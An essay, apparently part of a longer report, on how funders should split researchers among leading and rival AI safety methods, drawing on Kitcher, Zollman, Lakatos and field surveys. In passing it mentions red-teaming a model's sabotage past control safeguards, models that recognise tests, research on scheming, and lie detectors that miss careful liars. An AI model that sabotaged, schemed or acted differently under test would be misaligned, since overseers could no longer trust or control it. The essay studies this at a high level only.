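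The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result fits a hypothesis and what new predictions the hypothesis makes. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proofs and mostly have to think about the problem. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, though he thinks it is harder than checking a number.

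The speed argument is strongest for a rival technique that changes one step of the pipeline and aims at failures that short tests can reveal. Researchers could usually compare DPO with RLHF within weeks, as long as they tuned both equally and used several varied tests. If a technique loses a comparison like that, there is little reason to wait for a better result. The argument also applies to tools that can be tested on a practical task with known answers. Once somebody had chosen suitable tasks, experiments could show fairly quickly that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting known concepts. Testing whether sparse autoencoders help people discover unknown concepts takes longer, because it requires skilled people and models with hidden flaws.

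Debate takes longer to test because its results depend on human judges. AI judges make the experiments faster, but they add another proxy, and debate has not always helped AI and human judges equally. Researchers can test weight-sparse transformers quickly on small models, where they can check the explanations directly. The method's prospects on large models depend on whether it can be made to use less compute, and the small experiments give only limited evidence about that.

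Fast experiments are least useful for judging methods meant for systems much more capable than today's. Developers can already test AI control by having one team try to get a model's sabotage past the safeguards. A safeguard that fails against a weak attacker isn't worth keeping as it is, but one that succeeds may still fail against a stronger model. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can start by trying to write a specification for a narrow system and check a proof. Failure after a serious attempt would count heavily against the programme. Even if they succeed, they will still have to show that the approach works for a system that acts in the wider world, where the mathematical model is much more likely to leave something out.

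## How many researchers should work on a method that is behind

Guaranteed safe AI and other methods meant for far more capable AI systems may stay unproven for years, however quickly researchers run experiments, and funders have to decide before then how many people should work on them. A researcher choosing her own project can ask which method is more likely to work, but a funder choosing for a whole field also has to consider what everyone else is working on, because the field succeeds if any one of its methods does.

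### Why a field should not put everyone on the favourite

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and have two methods for finding it, one more promising than the other. If every chemist picks the more promising method, nobody tries the other, although the group would be more likely to find the structure if a few people did.

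Suppose ten researchers can work on two safety methods. With n people, the leading method succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ). With m people, the trailing method succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ᵐ). Neither can do better than 0.6 or 0.3, and each extra person closes half of the remaining distance to that limit. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

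P = 1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ)] · [1 − 0.3(1 − 0.5ᵐ)]

| People on the leader | People on the rival | Leader works | Rival works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.150 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.598 | 0.225 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.595 | 0.263 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.591 | 0.281 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 | 0.291 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The best split puts four of the ten researchers on the rival method, even though it is half as likely to work as the leading one. If all ten work on the leading method, the tenth raises the field's chance of success by 0.0006. As the first person on the rival method, she would raise it by 0.06, about a hundred times as much.

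This result depends on how quickly extra people stop being useful. If each person closed only a tenth of the remaining distance instead of half, putting all ten on the leading method would give it a 39% chance, while a split of six and four would give the field 36%. Putting everyone on the leader would then be best. So the case for funding a rival is strongest when the established method already has plenty of people.

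The rival's chances affect the best split less than one might expect. If its limit were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the best plan would still put three people on it, but doing so would raise the field's chance only from 59.9% to 61.3%. A funder could reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify organising a second team.

Kitcher's chemists could also recognise the right structure once they found it, but safety researchers may think a method works and later discover that it fails on a more capable model. This gives them another reason to develop a second method, as a check on the first.

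### When both methods fail for the same reason

The example assumes that the rival's failure has nothing to do with the leader's. But both methods might depend on the same assumption, for instance that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour after release. Let s be the probability that the shared assumption is true, and suppose that both methods fail if it is false. If L and R are the two methods' overall chances of success, as before, then

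P = s · [1 − (1 − L/s)(1 − R/s)]

| Probability that the shared assumption is true | All ten on the leader | Six and four | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shared weakness) | 0.599 | 0.706 | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 | 0.599 | 0.635 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.599 | 0.595 | −0.004 |

In the last row, the leading method could succeed whenever the rival could, so the four people on the rival are wasted.

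A funder therefore needs to know why a rival might fail, as well as how likely it is to succeed. DPO is poor insurance against the failure of RLHF, because both rely on human preferences as a guide to safety. AI control is better insurance, since it is supposed to work even if training has left the model badly aligned. But the insurance is incomplete, because developers of both RLHF and AI control have to test their methods on models that may recognise tests.

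### How ambition can spread researchers out

If every researcher wants to work on the method more likely to succeed, someone has to persuade four of them to work on the other one. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can help, because a scientist who wants to make the discovery herself has a reason to avoid a method that many others are working on.

In the example, suppose that everyone on a successful method is equally likely to get the credit, and ignore the possibility that both methods succeed. With seven people on the leading method and three on the rival, each of the seven has an 8.5% chance of credit (0.595 divided by 7) and each of the three has an 8.8% chance. Anyone who switched methods would lower her chance to 7.5% or less. So ambitious researchers would settle at seven and three, which gives the field a 70% chance of success, almost as high as with the best split.

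This works only if people get credit mainly for solving the problem. In AI safety, someone who joins a company to improve the established pipeline gets a high salary, access to the best models and results within months, whether or not the pipeline is adequate. Unlike each person's chance of winning Kitcher's prize, these rewards don't shrink much as more people join, so they keep drawing people to the leading method.

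### How fast sharing can kill the better method

Kitcher's researchers know their chances of success from the start, whereas real researchers learn them from their own and each other's results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists who chose between two methods and updated their beliefs using their own results and those they saw from colleagues. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed fastest, but they settled on the worse method more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only their own and two neighbours' results.

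For example, suppose an old method works 50% of the time and a new one works either 51% or 49% of the time. The true figure is 51%, but nobody knows it. Ten researchers lean very slightly towards the new method, and each tries it ten times. If they pool all 100 trials, there is about a 38% chance that the new method succeeds fewer than 50 times and looks worse than the old one. If that happens, everyone goes back to the old method, and no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake.

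In a ring, each researcher sees 30 trials. The evidence is about as likely to mislead any one of them, but it misleads all ten at once less than 6% of the time. Usually somebody carries on with the new method, and the others can learn from her later results.

Zollman found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that scientists who start with strong opinions also keep both methods in use, because a few bad results don't change their minds. But a group with both strong opinions and little communication did badly, because its members took far too long to agree. A field that already has stubborn supporters on each side therefore has less reason to worry about sharing results too quickly.

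Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the doctor Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, although earlier researchers had reported some. Most doctors then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and blamed stomach acid. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in most patients with ulcers, which won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman suggests that if fewer people had heard about Palmer's study, some might have kept looking for bacteria and found the answer sooner.

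The case fits his model imperfectly. Palmer missed the bacterium because he didn't use the silver stain that makes it easy to see, not because he had a run of bad luck, so ten more studies like his would have found nothing either. The field needed someone to question the test, as Michael and colleagues did when they gave debate a different kind of judge after the failures of 2022. Limiting communication would not have made anyone question the test, though it might have left more people free to do so.

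*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. It found that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the two methods are nearly equal, the group is small, or each scientist gathers little data at a time. On easier problems, groups that shared everything were about as reliable and much quicker. Likewise, in the small example, if the new method worked 60% of the time and the group was unsure whether the figure was 60% or 40%, 100 pooled trials would mislead the group only about 2% of the time.

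AI safety has problems of both kinds. Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders on so many detection tasks that fast publication mostly saved people from wasted work. It is much harder to tell whether debate or RLHF will cope better with systems far beyond human ability, and all the evidence so far is weak and indirect. Even there, secrecy would do harm, because other researchers also need shared results to catch errors. A funder can instead keep a method from being dropped too early by paying a few people to continue with it after the first bad results.

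### Funders that tolerate early failure

The best-known evidence that such patience works comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private body, funds people instead of projects. It appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, mostly pays for defined projects lasting three to five years, and scientists whose projects have gone badly struggle to get them renewed.

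The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but didn't have HHMI's support. HHMI chooses people who are already doing well, so the economists gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier records resembled those of HHMI's scientists.

After their appointment, HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, we would expect fewer flops, so this suggests that its scientists were taking more risks.

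The study can't show that tolerance of failure caused the difference. HHMI also gave its scientists generous funding and prestige, and scientists weren't randomly assigned to the two funders. The weighting could correct only for differences that show up in a scientist's record, and HHMI's selection panels may have seen promise that the record doesn't show. Everyone in the study had also already succeeded at something, so the results are little help in deciding whether a funder should be equally patient with an untested team. People proposing a rival safety method are often untested.

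### How reviewers score unfamiliar ideas

A new method has to get funded before anyone can be patient with it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested how expert reviewers treat novelty, using a real competition for research grants at a leading American medical school. The study had 150 short proposals and 142 reviewers. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores.

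The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. That drop could keep a borderline proposal from being funded, but not an outstanding one.

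Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they see more faults in subjects they know well. This is evidence against the idea that experts favour work like their own.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparison of HHMI with NIH. But Boudreau and colleagues didn't follow the proposals to see which ones succeeded, and many new ideas are bad, so reviewers may have been right to mark the novel ones down. Even so, a funder who wants some unusual projects probably won't get enough of them by ranking proposals on their average score, and would do better to set aside part of the budget for them.

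### Shimi's case for productive mistakes

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022), an essay published by the AI company Conjecture, gives the fullest defence within AI safety of funding many flawed approaches. It assumes that no existing proposal for aligning AI is good enough to bet on. People who trust the established pipeline, such as Garriga-Alonso, would reject that today, but the argument can also work with a weaker premise. In the example of the ten researchers, the leading method has about a 60% chance of success, and it is still worth putting people on the rival.

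Shimi then claims that research rarely advances through an idea that is clearly right from the start. He points to Copernicus, to chemists who worked out molecular formulas by combining several partial approaches, and to computer science, which grew out of an arid debate about the foundations of mathematics. He takes the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". The two formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved while proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

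These examples, like Hooker's history of neural networks, all come from successes. Shimi concedes that most strange ideas will be garbage, but he doesn't estimate how many, which a funder would need to know at least roughly. Shimura also wrote that he had tried to imitate Taniyama and found it quite difficult to make good mistakes. If a great mathematician struggled to do this on purpose, a grant committee may have trouble identifying people who can.

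The next premise is that an approach can be useful before it works. Shimi describes his doubts about seven research programmes and what he has learned from each. One is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the Alignment Research Center's problem of how to get a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Shimi disagrees with how the center states the problem and with every solution it proposes, but he thinks ELK has pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain exactly why they can't.

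He judges such work with a test from the startup investor Paul Graham. When Graham hears a lame idea, he asks what great company it could be the beginning of. Microsoft, for example, began by selling a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair, a computer for hobbyists, which must have looked like a very small business. The test is a good exercise for a reviewer who tends to dismiss anything new, though Graham admits that he sometimes can't think of an answer. But it requires only a plausible story, which an imaginative supporter can nearly always supply. Lakatos's demand for predictions that come true is much harder to satisfy.

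Shimi's last premise is that any single line of research yields less and less new evidence, so a field needs people who look in different places. He objects to the popular question of which alignment researcher you would most like ten copies of, because ten copies would all miss the same things. He notes that Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at seeing what the known physics already implied. The premise is probably the strongest part of the essay, and the same assumption of diminishing returns makes it worth splitting the ten researchers. But it supports variety only if the lines of research differ in how they could fail.

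From these premises, Shimi concludes that the field should put more work into many imperfect approaches and learn from their mistakes as fast as possible. He expects some readers to object that this is too slow, since he thinks there may be only 5 to 15 years left. His reply, that people should speed science up by studying what has held it back, is more of a hope than an answer. Shah and colleagues also worry about short deadlines, but they conclude that researchers should concentrate on methods that fit current training. Shimi also doesn't say how many people each approach should get, so someone could accept his whole argument and still give the rivals very little.

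Some of his seven examples have since grown. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 20 to 40 full-time people work on extracting knowledge that a model has but doesn't state, the question behind ELK. Three of the others remain very small. The review estimates that 1 to 10 people work on natural abstractions, 1 to 5 on building safety around how human brains produce social instincts, and about 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that includes the infra-Bayesianism on Shimi's list. These numbers indicate which questions others found worth taking up, but they don't measure which mistakes were productive.

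### Where AI safety researchers work

The same review, by the research group Arb Research, gives rough estimates for most of the field, covering the year to November 2025.

| Line of work | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Training models towards better outputs, as in the established pipeline | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Safeguards around a finished model, such as filters and monitors | More than 100 |
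| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
| Unlearning | 10–50 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

These figures are very uncertain, with ranges such as 5 to 50 and 10 to 100. The reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects. According to the review's *Methodology*, the same people can appear under several headings, so readers can't add up the rows. The review also favours work that is easy to write a paper about, so it probably misses some of the newest ideas. In a comment on *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, one reader pointed out that a section listed publications whose titles seemed to have been made up by a language model.

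*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. The figure of 600 is too low if more than 500 people train models towards better outputs and hundreds more do everything else in the table. The table and the estimate evidently define safety research differently, since much of the work at AI companies is as much product development as safety research. A commenter on the analysis also thought that it left out dozens of organisations.

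Even allowing for large errors, the established pipeline has far more people than any single rival. That doesn't prove the balance is wrong. The review covers around 70 lines of research, and a field with many rivals can't give each of them four people in ten. Companies also hire most of the people who work on the pipeline, and no outside funder could move them to something else. But if returns diminish at all quickly, a researcher who joins three others on a promising rival will probably add more than one who joins 500 on the pipeline.

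The amount of work on a method doesn't closely follow its test results either. Sparse autoencoders lost their main comparisons in early 2025, yet the review lists 44 pieces of work on them and similar tools from that year. It lists 6 on debate, which had recovered from its early failures, and doesn't estimate how many people work on debate. Some of the work on sparse autoencoders will have begun before the bad results came out, and some of it produced those results. Still, a method's popularity seems to depend a lot on how easy it is to start a project. A small sparse autoencoder is easy to train, whereas a good study of debate may need a year and a team of skilled debaters.

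AI agents began to do some of the research in 2026, so counting people also became a less reliable guide to how much work each method gets. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly refined established techniques, so labs that use similar agents could add thousands of attempts at those techniques without hiring anyone.

Outside the companies, much of the money comes from a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Governments pay for some of the less popular approaches. In the UK, for example, the research agency ARIA funds guaranteed safe AI, and the AI Security Institute supports the learning-theoretic agenda. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which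 the institute runs to fund independent research.

### The charge of insularity

Transformer argues that the field's small size and close personal ties narrow the range of ideas it takes seriously. Most of its donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. Many of its researchers live in London or around San Francisco, and they often share offices, houses and friends with the people who fund them. The article concludes that the field concentrates its research in a few areas instead of exploring many.

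The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which includes work on sparse autoencoders and other attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it misguided and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academic researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore their conferences and keep reinventing existing methods. The article also cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. The paper warns that a small group of researchers who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

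The companies also screen research themselves. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. He said researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Work on a safety method that makes the company's current models look bad might never start there.

People in the field defend its habits mainly by saying they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says it is much easier to hire someone he knows than to vet a stranger. These savings are real, but hiring acquaintances works against people with unfamiliar ideas, who are also less likely to know anyone in the field.

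The article relies on interviews and examples, so it can't show how much research the field's insularity has prevented. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, is also the main funder of both Transformer and the Arb Research review, so it is paying for criticism of its own influence. This suggests some openness, though it also illustrates how few sources of money there are. Insiders do sometimes abandon a fashionable method. Google DeepMind's team, for example, published its bad results on sparse autoencoders and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

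Zollman's model suggests that researchers are most likely to drop a good method together when they all hear about each other's results quickly. Safety researchers are in this position, because they read the same forums and learn of new results within days. Their distance from university researchers could help, because separate groups can keep different methods alive. But in the model, scientists in a ring still learn from their neighbours, and results eventually reach everyone. If safety researchers don't read work on language processing, they can't benefit from the methods that survived there.

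## How long to protect a method that is behind

A funder who pays a few people to continue with a method after its first bad results must decide when to stop. Stopping too soon loses methods that would have recovered, while never stopping ties up money and people that could go to newer ideas. Philosophers argued about this in the 1970s without settling it. Computer scientists have since studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the loss from a bad stopping rule can be calculated.

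### Feyerabend's dilemma

Lakatos and his friend Paul Feyerabend planned a public debate in which Feyerabend would attack the idea that science follows rational rules and Lakatos would defend it. Lakatos died in 1974 without writing his half. Feyerabend published his half, *Against Method*, the next year and dedicated it to Lakatos, "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist", as a joke that Lakatos's standard for judging research programmes was anarchy in disguise.

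Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standard fails whether it is a binding rule or only a description of how well programmes are doing. Lakatos accepted that degenerating programmes can recover, so a rule that scientists must leave them and funders must stop supporting them would kill some that were going to. The rule would then exclude some of the best science, which was Lakatos's own criticism of Popper's rules. If the standard is only a description, it forbids nothing, and a scientist may stay with a failing programme for life. A time limit doesn't help, because supporters can always ask "why not wait a bit longer?", a question of Feyerabend's that Branahl (2024) quotes in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*.

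Lakatos replied that philosophers should judge how a programme is doing and leave scientists and funders to decide what to do about it. He thought people could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted that it had made no new predictions, or that its predictions had turned out false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position to a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone.

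Feyerabend sent Lakatos drafts of the argument over several years, but in his surviving letters Lakatos only threatens cheerfully to refute him and never gives an answer. Alan Musgrave, who had edited a book with Lakatos, tried to answer the argument in 1976. Musgrave also co-wrote the encyclopedia's article, which still calls the dilemma an open problem.

The comparison with the police is a little unfair. A credit-rating agency can't stop anyone from lending to a shaky company, but its ratings influence what lenders do. An honest public record of a programme's failures could influence students and funders in the same way. The duty to admit failures is therefore more useful than the comparison suggests, though funders still have to decide how to act on the record.

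A funder can partly escape the dilemma by shrinking a programme instead of ending it. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, point out that a scientist isn't irrational to choose a less progressive programme, since nobody has shown that the safest choice is always the most rational. A whole field would still be foolish to put most of its people there. If a programme without results is cut from 22 researchers to two, it can still recover, and the rule still limits what the funder supports. But shrinking works badly for a method that needs twenty people to produce any results.

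### Programmes that are stuck but not failing

String theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, shows how hard it can be to apply Lakatos's standard to a programme that is still going. Physicists developed it around 1970 to explain the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Most abandoned it when another theory explained that force better. A few continued, and after 1984 string theory became the most popular candidate for a theory that unites gravity with the other forces. But by 2009 it had still not produced a new prediction that anyone could test.

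Johansson and Matsubara conclude that string theory is degenerating by Lakatos's criterion. String theorists had hoped, for example, to derive the constants of nature. When the theory instead allowed a vast number of possible values, some theorists proposed that there are many universes with different constants. But Johansson and Matsubara don't think physicists must abandon string theory by Lakatos's standard, because he advised replacing a degenerating programme with a progressive one, and no rival was progressive either.

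Lakatos may not have thought that people should keep a bad programme until a better one appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this reading, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without a replacement. An AI developer with no adequate safety method can also choose not to build the system, an option physicists lack.

Branahl proposes a third category, the stagnant programme, for work that is neither progressing nor degenerating. A programme belongs there if it meets four conditions:

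- it has gone so long without experimental results that its own members regard this as a problem
- no rival programme is making progress
- something outside the programme prevents it from being tested, such as an experiment that nobody can afford, and the fault doesn't lie in the theory or in a badly posed question
- the problem is too important to abandon.

Sparse autoencoders don't qualify for protection as a tool for detecting known concepts, because researchers could test them against linear probes, and the probes did better. Methods meant for systems far beyond human ability have a stronger claim, since nobody can test them on systems that don't exist. Whether they meet the second condition depends on what counts as progress. RLHF keeps improving the behaviour of today's models, so its supporters would call it a rival that is making progress. Its critics would reply that neither RLHF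 nor any other method has made measurable progress on the systems they worry about.

The fourth condition needs changing before a funder uses it. Branahl's signs of importance include strong financial support and many young researchers. Unlike string theory, a method with three supporters has neither. A funder trying to protect neglected ideas should directly judge how important the problem is.

Calling a programme stagnant also doesn't show that people should work on it now. Branahl wants the label to encourage patience. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that when the available tests are extremely limited, researchers should usually wait and return to the problem when models are more capable. If an outside obstacle is blocking progress, extra people may not help much until it is gone. A funder could reasonably keep a stagnant programme small and write down what would have to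 change before it grows again.

### The IQ verdict and the ideas that history forgot

A verdict can be wrong even when a rival does seem to be ahead. In 1974, Peter Urbach judged that the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ was degenerating. Lakatos, who invented the standard Urbach applied, actively helped with the paper. Flynn's results from fourteen countries upset the verdict in 1987 by showing that people far outscored their own parents and grandparents.

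Flynn's finding established that environments can produce very large differences between groups, though it does not identify the cause of every such difference. Urbach may still have described the record up to 1974 accurately, but it would have been a mistake to treat his description as a forecast. A funder who had allowed the environmental programme five more years would have closed it eight years before the decisive evidence appeared. That evidence came from a different kind of comparison, between generations. So a funder reviewing a failing programme should ask both how many years have passed and whether anyone has tried a different test.

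This example has a serious weakness as an argument for patience. Philosophers retell it because the verdict was overturned, and few people write about programmes that stayed dismissed. Suppose 200 programmes fall behind and 10 of them recover. Historians write about all 10 that recovered and only 10 of the 190 that didn't. Someone who reads all their books will think half of such programmes recover, when the true figure is 5%.

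The record can also make recovery look rarer than it is. A programme that everyone abandons cannot recover, so it looks like a failure even if its central idea was sound. If 95 of those 190 programmes ended only because people stopped working on them, then 10 of the 105 programmes that got a proper chance recovered, or nearly 10%.

Whether a funder should protect a method that is behind depends on how likely it is to recover. Suppose that protecting a method for five years costs $2 million and that its recovery would be worth $100 million. Protection is then worthwhile if the chance of recovery is above 2%. A funder can't estimate that chance from stories about Copernicus or IQ. A better way would be to list every safety method that is behind today, including those nobody likes, and check in five years how many have recovered. Arb Research's review of the field could supply most of the list.

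### How dropping the worse half can lose the winner

Machine-learning researchers often have more possible settings for a network than they have computing time to test fully. One common solution is successive halving. They give every candidate a small training budget, drop the half with the worst scores, double each remaining candidate's total budget, and repeat until one is left.

| Candidates left | Total budget each has received | Cost of this round |
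|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |

With eight candidates, this costs 20 units. Giving all eight the full budget would cost 64. The saving is large, and a funder choosing among safety methods might well want to copy the procedure. But it relies on early scores predicting later ones. In this invented case, they don't:

| Budget | Leader's score | Rival's score | Leader's gain | Rival's gain |
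|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50 | – | – |
| 2 | 68 | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 71 | 70 | 3 | 10 |
| 8 | 72 | 80 | 1 | 10 |

A funder who keeps only the higher-scoring method after any of the first three rounds will drop the rival and never learn that it would have won by eight points. Dropping it after the third round would be the most regrettable, because by then it is only one point behind.

It is safe to drop the method that is behind if both scores are within half the final gap of their final values, because the better method must then be ahead. The final gap here is 8 points, so both scores would have to be within 4 points. At a budget of 4, the leader is 1 point short of its final score, but the rival is 10 points short. Nobody knows the final gap in advance, but a funder can check whether a method's scores have levelled off, and should be wary of dropping one that is still climbing.

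A variant called Hyperband reduces the risk by running several contests, some of which start with fewer candidates and give each a larger first budget. A funder could also exempt one low-scoring method from the cuts. In the contest with eight candidates, taking one extra method all the way to a budget of 8 would use at most 7 more units, for a total of 27, which is still less than half of what funding all eight fully would take. The best choice for the exemption is a method whose supporters can explain why it is behind and when that should change, as the developers of image transformers could.

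Research projects are also harder to restart than training runs. Researchers can retrain a network with a rejected setting at any time, but when a funder closes a project, its members take other jobs and much of what they know goes with them. That is a reason for funders to make the early cuts less severe than the algorithm does, and to pay for a written record of any project they close.

### Judging a method by how fast it improves

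In the invented case, a funder who looked at gains instead of scores could have spotted the rival early. After the second round, the leader has gained 3 points and the rival 10. If both keep gaining at that rate with each doubling of the budget, the leader will reach 74 and the rival 80 at a budget of 8. The forecast for the leader is two points too high, but the ranking is correct. This calculation applies Laudan's rule about pursuit. It requires two rounds of results, because a single round doesn't give a rate of improvement.

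The same calculation would also favour a rival that scored 50, 60, 63 and 64. After two rounds, nobody can distinguish it from the one that reached 80. After the third, they are easy to tell apart because this rival has 63 points and the other has 70, and finding out takes only two more units. So the funder should fund a third round and set a target for it, such as 68 points. The target should not require overtaking the leader, because even the good rival hasn't done so by then.

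Gains are noisier than scores because each gain is the difference between two measurements. In the second round, the rival gained 7 points more than the leader. If every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, a rival improving only as fast as the leader will seem to gain at least that much more about 12% of the time. A funder watching many weak methods will probably see several large gains that are due to chance.

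A method can also improve quickly because its developers copy the leading method's data and training tricks. Its score may then stop rising once it matches the leader's, since there is nothing left to copy. Fast improvement is a better sign that a method could overtake the leader when it comes from something the leader doesn't use.

A leading method can seem to improve slowly only because it is already close to a perfect score. If it goes from refusing 98% of harmful requests to 99%, it has halved its failures, while a rival that goes from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its own. Yet the rival has gained ten times as many percentage points. Comparing the share of remaining failures that each method removes is safer, although the last few failures may be the hardest to remove.

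### Stopping rules that researchers can use

Google DeepMind's team uses an unusually strict rule for projects that begin with curiosity instead of a specific task. Researchers explore for a fixed period. The team aims for "an aggressive two weeks" but accepts that other people may need longer. The researchers then look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they move on to another approach or project.

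The rule has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether an idea is hopeless. It limits how long people can follow an interesting question without testing their ideas. The test can be modest. For example, researchers who think they know why a model acts deceptively can predict which small change to a prompt will make it stop.

How well the rule works depends on the task. The team asks whether success would convince people that they were closer to the goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every model that lies more carefully.

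A stopping rule tied to a poor measure can keep a project going too long. The team studied sparse autoencoders because they might make any activation readable, but says it learned little in the first six months about whether they could. Reconstruction error kept falling, so a rule to stop when it levelled off would have kept the work going.

The reader of Google DeepMind's post who brought up Newton and Darwin also objects that demanding results within ten years creates a sense of scarcity, which discourages curiosity-driven work. They worry that researchers will give up on fundamental progress before they know what they have given up. Another reader answers that such curiosity also helped create today's dangerous AI systems, so it is a poor guide on its own. A two-week limit is easy to apply to a question about an existing model, but it makes little sense for debate with human judges, because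 Michael's team needed nearly a year to get one informative result.

Longer projects need a series of budgets, with a review before each one. The number of failed reviews that should end a project is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a good method has an 80% chance of passing each yearly review, a poor one has a 30% chance, and the results of different reviews are independent.

| Rule | Good methods that survive four reviews | Poor methods that survive four reviews | Average years spent on a poor method |
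|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one failure | 41% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Stop after two failures in a row | 90% | 22% | 2.9 |

Under the strict rule, the funder drops most of the good methods, while under the lenient rule it keeps nearly all of them but spends about twice as long on each poor one. Which rule is better depends on what share of the methods are good and how much is lost when a good one is dropped. If only one method in a hundred is good, the extra time spent on the other ninety-nine may not be worth it.

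The second review adds much less if it repeats the first one's mistake. Debate failed two studies in a row in 2022, and a rule that dropped a method after two failures would have ended it. But in both studies the judges could consult the story themselves, so the second was not an independent test of whether debate helps people who can't. A funder who allows a second attempt should ask for a test in which the method could fail for a different reason.

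A method's supporters and its funder have to agree on the rule before the results come in. For debate, they might have written that an opponent should help a judge who can't check the facts alone. To pass, judges would have to be at least five points more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who chooses which answer to defend. They would also have set a limit, such as two studies in eighteen months, and named someone outside the project to decide whether debate had passed. If debate failed, one person might have stayed on to publish the results and watch for a reason to restart, such as models becoming much better at arguing.

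A rule like this can still be wrong, since people write it when they know least about the method. They should be able to change it, but only if they state publicly what they have learned and what they now expect. Lakatos similarly allowed supporters to protect their central idea after a failure, as long as they admitted the failure and made a new prediction.

### The case for improving existing methods before a deadline

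Every rule so far assumes there is time for another round. If developers build very powerful AI within a few years, a method that needs fifteen years to mature may be useless even if its central idea is right.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues for working mainly with existing methods. It considers AI systems that match human experts in some important fields, and says models could plausibly automate much of AI research within a couple of years. It argues that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment thoroughly by then, so developers should expect to make mistakes and build many ways of catching them. The title compares these safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

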